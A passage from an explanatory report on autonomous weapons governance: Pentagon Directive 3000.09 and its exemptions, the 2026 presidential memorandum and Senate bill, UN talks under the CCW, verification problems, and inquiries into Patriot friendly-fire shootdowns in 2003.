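Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 directive nor its replacement makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. It also noted that the new text replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional and only followed the department's style guide. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He wanted clearer language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the directive the same way.

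The change from "shall" to "will" probably matters little, since the directive binds the department's staff either way and uses "must" for the senior approvals. The objection about who decides is stronger. Senior reviewers verify that a weapon's design allows appropriate judgment, but if the weapon is exempt from senior review, the service developing it has to decide this for itself. The directive gives neither of them a standard for deciding this.

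### Who signs, and what they check

A military service that wants an autonomous weapon generally needs senior officials to approve it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, must sign both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering must also sign the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also sign the second. Any of the three officials at either stage can stop the weapon by refusing to sign.

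Formal development usually begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so a service can experiment with early prototypes without asking for approval. Fielding means any operational use, however the service acquired the weapon, so a service that uses a prototype in war still needs the second review.

Before development, the reviewers look mainly at designs and plans. For a munition that finds and attacks vehicles, they would check that it stays within the area and time its commander intends, that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to civilian cars, and that it resists tampering. They would also want a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

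Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers need evidence from demonstrations that crews can exercise judgment with the finished weapon, and from tests that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Its controls must include a clear way to switch functions off. The service also needs a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

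A weapon that contains AI must also comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy. The audit that KJZZ reported suggests that help with compliance is scarce. The group that helps educate staff about the department's responsible-AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026. Six of the ten project officials in the audit said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

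The service must return an approved weapon for a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits. Moving a vehicle-hunting munition from a desert to a city or retraining its software could be such a change. The directive sets no threshold for how much change requires a new review. The service makes the first judgment and can ask a working group that includes lawyers and testers for advice on whether a weapon needs review.

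Any of the four signing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver if there is an urgent military need. The waiver removes the two senior approvals and their checklists, but the judgment standard, the testing requirements and the duty to follow the law of war remain. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of each waiver and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

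The public learns much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often reviewers reject a weapon, which makes it hard to judge whether the review is an obstacle or a formality.

### The four exemptions

Some weapons need no senior review:

1. **Semi-autonomous weapons**, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
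2. **Local defence:** operator-supervised weapons that protect a base with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack sends so many missiles or drones at once that the defenders can't deal with them one by one. The weapon may select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
3. **Defence of uncrewed craft:** operator-supervised weapons that protect drones or uncrewed vessels on operations, again by attacking only materiel.
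4. **Non-lethal force:** autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, in accordance with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

Exempt weapons still need tests, a legal review and the usual approvals for buying equipment. Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 sped up some of these reviews, which are the main checks left on an exempt counter-drone weapon. The directive also calls for a written record of why an exemption applies. Commanders must get the senior approval before using an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions.

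### Three weapons under the directive

A destroyer's laser, such as HELIOS, is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if a sailor selects each drone, or the particular group of drones, that it targets. If the laser also has an automatic mode, it can still be exempt from review under the local defence exception, because it protects a crewed ship.

But the exemption does not cover every target a captain might want to shoot at. A single camera drone circling the ship for an hour is hardly a saturation attack, and may not be an attack at all. A piloted aircraft is also a hard case, because firing at it means firing at the person inside, and the directive has no separate rule for this.

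The operator must also be able to stop the engagement in time. Nobody could do that once a 300 kW beam was on, so to count as operator-supervised, such a laser would need a delay or warning before firing that gives someone enough time to object.

A microwave weapon that protects a base gets the same treatment. It is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the drones, and the local-defence exemption can cover an automatic mode if an operator supervises it. Again, the operator needs time to intervene before the weapon fires. If it fires as soon as a drone comes within range, the supervision may be too nominal for the exemption. The service would then have to argue that the weapon is non-lethal or get the signatures.

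Whether a loitering munition that seeks vehicles counts as autonomous depends on what the operator selects. It is semi-autonomous if the operator watches the video and picks a lorry, or picks a particular convoy before launch and the munition attacks only that convoy. If the operator orders it to destroy any lorry of a certain model within ten square kilometres, the operator has selected only a type of target, so the munition is autonomous. No exemption applies, because the munition does not protect a base or a ship and its force is lethal.

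Many munitions could operate either semi-autonomously or autonomously. If engineers add a mode that selects targets automatically to a munition that used to need an operator's choice, the whole weapon needs senior review, even if crews rarely use that mode. When jamming cuts the link to its operator, a munition remains semi-autonomous if it continues towards the lorry the operator selected, but it is autonomous if it is designed to look for another lorry instead.

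| Weapon and mode | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's laser; a sailor selects each drone | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode that no exemption covers |
| Ship's laser; fires by itself at a drone swarm, and a sailor can stop it in time | Operator-supervised | No |
| Microwave weapon at a base; fires by itself, and an operator can stop it in time | Operator-supervised | No, against a time-critical or saturation attack |
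| Microwave weapon at a base; fires by itself, and nobody can stop it in time | Autonomous | Yes, unless its force counts as non-lethal |
| Loitering munition; the operator picks the lorry or convoy | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Loitering munition; attacks any lorry of a given model in an area | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

### Is a beam weapon non-lethal?

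Only the exemption for non-lethal force lets an autonomous weapon skip senior review when no operator supervises it. If that exemption covered beam weapons, a military service could field an unsupervised laser or microwave weapon without review by the four senior officials.

Drones are materiel, and armed forces usually call beams non-kinetic because they don't hit the target with an object. Whether the exemption covers beam weapons used against drones therefore depends on the word "non-lethal". The exemption requires the force to comply with the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.03E* (2013), the directive on non-lethal weapons. Under that directive, a weapon isn't non-lethal merely because it attacks only uncrewed drones and so kills nobody. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, the directive describes weapons that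 work by "means other than gross physical destruction" and whose effects are meant to be "relatively reversible", on equipment as well as people. A related Department of Defense instruction says that such weapons should minimise the risk of permanent damage to materiel, though the risk doesn't have to be zero.

A laser that burns through a drone's wing fails this test, because the wing does not recover. A dazzler such as ODIN would probably pass, and so may be exempt, if the drone's camera works again once the light is off.

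A microwave weapon is harder to classify. A weak pulse may only disrupt the flight computer, which would work again after a restart if the drone hadn't crashed. A stronger pulse burns out transistors, which is permanent damage but hardly gross physical destruction, since the drone may look untouched. If the weapon is designed to burn out electronics, rather than doing so occasionally as a side effect, the exemption probably doesn't cover it.

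The directive on non-lethal weapons doesn't apply to electronic warfare, and American doctrine has long treated directed energy as a tool of electronic warfare. If officials classify a microwave weapon that way, the non-lethal directive doesn't govern it, and it is hard to see how the weapon could then comply with that directive. Staff in a hurry might miss this problem because the flow chart in Directive 3000.09, which helps them decide whether a weapon needs senior review, has a box for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel but omits the reference to the non-lethal directive.

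The narrow reading fits the text better. On that reading, an unsupervised microwave weapon that destroys drones' electronics needs both senior approvals.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

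The memorandum gives little guidance on what to change. The update must respect the chain of command and fit four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a critic could call the senior review such a barrier. Under assurance, AI must be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that a person watches and can stop would meet that definition, so the definition doesn't require a human to approve each shot.

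The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. His point is fair for malfunctions, but a reliable weapon can still attack the wrong type of target if its orders are bad.

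The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The congressional defence committees should know which, because the law requires the secretary to notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

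### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. Officials approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it, and the only edition available to the public dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Bloomberg reviewed the new edition.

According to Bloomberg, the doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It then describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines,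 but it doesn't supply them. Another addition, on reducing civilian harm, came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A Pentagon official responded that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, since the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the official didn't define "critical", and the promise is stricter than Directive 3000.09. A human is on the loop, rather than in it, if AI initiates an action and the person only monitors it.

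The doctrine doesn't cancel the directive, so a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself would still need senior review or an exemption. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, so decision-support software that only proposes targets can shape thousands of attacks without the senior officials reviewing it.

### The Senate's 2027 defence bill

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which the Arms Control Association describes in detail. The committee's Republican majority accepted provisions on autonomous weapons that largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

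The draft would write the senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by changing the directive. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements for the weapons themselves:

- human operators can supervise the weapon and have a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control;
- the people in control receive adequate monitoring data;
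- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to set up the repository of failures and near misses, and report incidents and details of its safety testing to Congress.

The requirement for supervision could be the largest change. Under the directive, a vehicle-hunting munition may operate out of radio contact if the senior officials approve it. Under the Senate draft, its designers would have to show that operators can supervise it and intervene. The effect would depend largely on whether a link that works until the enemy jams it meets that requirement. Keeping records could also be difficult, because a neural network can store camera images and confidence scores, but not the kind of reasons an officer would write down. The draft also does not explain what human judgment would mean in practice, so Human Rights Watch's main objection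 would still apply.

The draft would ban the use of AI, without exception, for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". At present this is a matter of policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The guidance that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI contained a similar prohibition, but NSPM-11 rescinded both. The rescission shows that a president can remove such a rule with a signature, but not that anyone plans to give AI a role in launch decisions. Directive 3000.09 has no specific rule on nuclear weapons.

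The ban wouldn't cover the use of AI in nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed prohibiting that in a separate bill, but the committee didn't include her proposal. AI might also analyse the warning data a president would act on, and so could influence the decision without formally making it.

None of these provisions had become law by autumn. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* said a related provision appeared only in the Senate version and left open whether the final act would include it.

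That provision would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The president can establish the command without new legislation, but may need legislation to give it the special powers over budgets and purchases that Hegseth wants. The Senate's version would also have authority over operational testing, so drones could be tested by the same people who want them quickly.

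### Suppliers and the limits they set

The directive gives companies that make AI models no role in approving weapons, but they can refuse to sell their models or set conditions on their use. When Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance instead of accepting "any lawful use", Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence contracts.

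Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking out. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law, because it gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a war than to the company's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether either designation was lawful.

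OpenAI agreed that its models could be used for "all lawful purposes", except that they may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each shot, so this condition may not exclude much. As further safeguards, OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, not aboard weapons, and that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so a looser directive would not change its terms.

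NSPM-11 then required agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their officers, not companies, answer for the use of force. It also argues that existing law already limits what those leaders and officers may do, and that a supplier able to withdraw its software during an operation would put troops in danger. Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail, that they are not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, and that a company may decide what it sells.

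The Pentagon's argument is strongest against a supplier that can switch off software already in use, while Anthropic's is strongest for limits that both sides know before they sign, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. But if every leading supplier insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have no one else to buy from, and a few companies would in effect set weapons policy.

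## International law and the UN talks

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must also obey international law, whatever a supplier's contract or the Pentagon's directive permits. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, so the general law of armed conflict governs them. States have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about whether that law is enough.

### What a commander must do now

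The most detailed duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Russia, China and the United Kingdom have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not, but customary law also binds them to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

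These duties fall on people. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to stop their subordinates' crimes. But a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove the commander's own guilt.

The law does not specify how much human control a weapon must have. For example, a commander might launch a munition that circles over an area for up to two hours and dives at any enemy air-defence radar it detects. Satellite images taken before launch show no civilians near the known radars. Ninety minutes later, the munition detects a radar that the enemy has moved into a village, beside a queue of people waiting for water. The munition sends no video, so the civilians' presence does not "become apparent" to anyone, and the munition attacks.

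Whether the commander broke the law by launching a munition without a video link depends on what was feasible, which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. One lawyer could argue that a link was available and the commander should have used it. Another could reply that jamming made a link useless, but that a fifteen-minute limit would have kept the satellite images current. A third might consider the check before launch sufficient because the radars hadn't moved for weeks. All three accept Article 57, but it doesn't specify a time limit.

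### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as Protocol IV bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether a force can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects.

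For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the second question depends on where and how long it runs. Reviewers of the radar-hunting munition would want to know whether it can mistake a civilian airport's radar for an air-defence radar. They might approve it only for areas without airports, so the commander would know that limit before using it.

The weakness of Article 36 is that each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. As a treaty rule, it also binds only the states that have joined the protocol. Türkiye, which has not joined, told the Geneva talks in September that each state conducts reviews only according to its own obligations. The United States has not joined either, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Neither Article 36 nor the Pentagon's directive specifies how much a weapon must change before it needs a new review.

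### The text of September 2026

The main talks take place under the CCW, the 1980 treaty on certain conventional weapons, in a group of governmental experts that any party can attend. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to it. The report contains a set of "elements" for a possible instrument and creates no new obligations.

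The GGE on LAWS took years to define a lethal autonomous weapon system. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described one as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Hours before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch said for the record that the definition depends on what the system "is capable of" doing, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

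He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the weapon picks the objects within it, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive draws almost the same line between a chosen tank formation and any tank of a certain model. But the directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon that is not meant to work autonomously in any mode, whereas the capability test could cover a weapon that its makers never intended to work autonomously.

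The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that a force complies with the law. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and require that its use and anticipated effects be understandable in different circumstances. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye declared that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand, and not to require constant direct control. On that reading, the frigate captain's order at noon could meet the requirement for the whole hour.

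Delegations also disagreed over which verbs to use. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch removed one paragraph from the draft because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which it said dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Elsewhere the group used "must", and Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the word as restating each state's existing obligations.

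When delegates met the following week to prepare the Review Conference, several listed what was missing, in the debate transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France named four gaps:

- legal reviews of modified weapons;
- limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters;
- technical standards for tests;
- how to apply accountability in practice.

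The United States also listed modifications among the issues still to be resolved. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to exercise judgment and control in practice, the question the radar example leaves open. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The Seventh Review Conference

CCW parties hold a review conference only every five years. The 2026 conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called on the conference to start negotiating a new protocol under a one-year mandate.

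Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, A News reported. The group could recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to one was "still open", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

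The group's previous mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) meeting report, was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements. It now has to produce the instrument itself. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS. A delegation that opposes a treaty can therefore take part for two years without having agreed to negotiate one.

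News reports differ on who blocked the stronger mandate. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian, says Russia obstructed tougher limits and dragged out the talks, while the United States also declined to support binding rules. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) says campaigners blamed major powers, including Russia and the United States.

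The September transcripts make it doubtful that Russia alone was decisive. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, but Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and India asked for more time to deliberate. CCW decisions need consensus, so any of these states could have blocked a treaty mandate. Persuading Russia would not have been enough if Türkiye had held to its position. Russia may still have done the most to slow the talks down. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), a campaign group's report, says that Russia accepted the rules of procedure in 2024 only on condition that observers' participation was restricted.

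In October 2026, a month before the Review Conference, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC says 163 states used it to call for negotiations on an instrument. Only about 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties. A government also gives up little by voting for a General Assembly resolution of this kind, because it isn't binding.

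The treaty's supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, 65 of the 128, can have a conference called to consider a new protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. There had been 44 nine months earlier, when Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on their behalf. But parties that are ready to negotiate may not be willing to bypass Russia and the United States. The conference would also have to adopt a protocol in the same way that states adopted the original convention, by consensus. The supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

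### What the governments want, and why

The **United States** wants to spell out in more detail how existing law applies before anyone writes new law. In September its delegate asked for a multi-year mandate, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states about their own practice. Its best argument is that technology and military practice change quickly, so a rule written without enough technical detail could soon be useless or ban the wrong things. But more than ten years of talks have not produced that detail, and voluntary exchanges would not require states to provide it.

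**Russia** also thinks existing law is sufficient. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, so a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. This could be true if a weapon recognises its targets better than a frightened soldier does. Because the benefit depends on the weapon's accuracy, the argument is a stronger reason for testing and limits than for having no new rules.

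Israel also opposed the treaty mandate in November, according to Khaama Press. At the talks, it has long made the similar argument that such systems may comply with the law better than soldiers do.

**China** told the September meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules within the CCW and would accept a mandate reached by consensus. Its position is further from the treaty supporters' than it appears. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as weapons that are lethal, run without human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond human expectations. Military powers would find such a narrow ban easier to accept. But if a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover almost no weapons in service, because any weapon that can be switched off would be exempt.

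The United Kingdom wants a mandate with broad support that keeps the September consensus intact. The argument for this is that rules on autonomous weapons achieve little if the states that build most of them stay out. The UK did not join the 2025 statement supporting negotiations, although it often calls the CCW its preferred forum, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

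The treaty's supporters reply that waiting is harmful. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law, and said that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not settle what was left unresolved in September. The radar example supports Austria's concern, because three governments could each adopt a different lawyer's answer. The supporters also disagree with each other. Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and political commitments, while South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warns against moving the talks elsewhere. LB.ua lists Ukraine, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

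The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most specific demands. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft elements and called for two more rules in any binding instrument. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This second rule would keep autonomous weapons away from targets whose status depends on how someone is using them at that moment. For example, a civilian lorry becomes a military objective when it carries ammunition, but it looks the same to a camera when it carries flour. The rule wouldn't have protected the people in the water queue, because an air-defence radar is military by nature. To protect them, the commander would still need limits on time and area.

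### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The CCW covers only conventional weapons. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It was the first time the two governments had said this together. The statement is not legally binding and provides no way to verify compliance. Like the ban in the Senate's defence bill, it covers the decision but not the warning data used to make it. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise that also covered the actions that inform the decision.

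### Could anyone check compliance?

It is much harder for an inspector to establish whether a person approves each shot than to count missile silos, because one drone can carry software for both human-approved and autonomous fire, and a unit can change the setting in seconds. The capability test deals with part of this problem, since it counts a drone with an autonomous mode as autonomous even if the mode is off. But a drone with a camera and a good processor may need only an update to acquire that mode. If "capable" includes what the drone could do after an update, the definition covers a large share of modern drones. If it doesn't, a state can comply and then install the update a day later.

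Random inspections illustrate the difficulty of verification. If a state secretly gives an autonomous mode to 5% of its drones, inspectors who examine 60 drones chosen at random have a 95% chance of examining at least one with that mode (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). That is a good detection rate for a few days' work, but it assumes that the inspectors can recognise the mode in the code and that nobody removed it just before the inspection.

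Few armed forces would let foreigners read their code. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report should require it to share source code or training data. Inspectors could instead record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters the program, and later check that a drone still runs the same version, while the state keeps its code secret. But a matching hash only shows that the software hasn't changed, not what it does, and inspectors would need to trust the hardware that reports it.

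Records of human approvals have a similar weakness, because the state being checked keeps them. Physical features are harder to change. If a munition's fuze arms only when it receives a coded signal from an operator, inspectors can examine the circuit, and a software update can't bypass a well-designed one. But armed forces that expect jamming have good reason to refuse such a circuit, because jamming could block the signal. This method would therefore work best for the weapons that worry treaty supporters least.

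A treaty can do some good without inspectors. Protocol IV has none, and no state is known to have fielded a weapon designed to blind people permanently. But armies gave up little by accepting it, whereas they expect autonomy to help them win. Rules about targets may be easier to enforce than rules about who approved a shot. If a state had promised not to build autonomous weapons that target people, a recovered munition whose software contained a target category for people would be evidence that the state had broken its promise. Investigators would still have to show that the munition could attack without an operator's choice.

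## What accident inquiries found about automated air defences

Since 1988, investigators have examined several cases in which an air defence unit shot down the wrong aircraft, to find out whether the mistake lay with the software, the operators or their commanders. Their findings are the longest record of how people supervise automated weapons in combat. In most of these accidents, a person approved the shot or could have stopped it.

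### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot system launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon in that mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Units used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast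 for a person to direct each step. The Army concluded from that experience that it could rely on the mode.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was again to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, and this exception led to the first shootdown.

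### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was returning to Kuwait from a night mission over Iraq. The sequence of events below comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

1. Before take-off, ground crew tested the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio signal with a code. The equipment later failed, probably because it lost power, and no warning light told the crew.
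2. The pilot began to descend towards his base. The jet's flight path now matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
3. The crew of a Patriot battery saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

The Patriot crew obeyed their rules of engagement. The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. One was the computer's very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles worldwide instead of only the ones Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had taught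 them little about false alarms.

Several other safeguards were missing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked on their own, not that the weapon chose its targets without them. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler IFF code, Mode 1, but the battery didn't have the Mode 1 codes loaded. Having them might have saved the Tornado, unless the power failure had disabled that mode too. The planners had also not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries when they wrote the return routes.

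American investigators put more weight on problems with the jet. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The failure contributed, but the lack of an IFF response is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a failed transponder or missing codes can also cause it. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking IFF after every take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the equipment can fail.

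### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. That arrangement failed eleven days later, when U.S. missiles downed a Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and Hawley together describe most of the sequence.

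1. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile.
2. The command centre above the battery also marked the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that it was the target.
4. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
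5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The attack destroyed one jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported by the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley believes that the director only wanted to get the batteries ready, and either didn't know they were in automatic mode or forgot. If so, a person approved the action that killed White without deciding to shoot. The standby switch was meant to give people a second decision, but in automatic mode, using it launched the missiles.

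The reports from the two batteries made everyone more confident that the missile was real. But *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The same interference could have produced both reports, so the second did little to confirm the first. Hawley thinks there was no missile. In his account, the interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been and found the F/A-18 instead.

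An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Why trusting the software was a mistake

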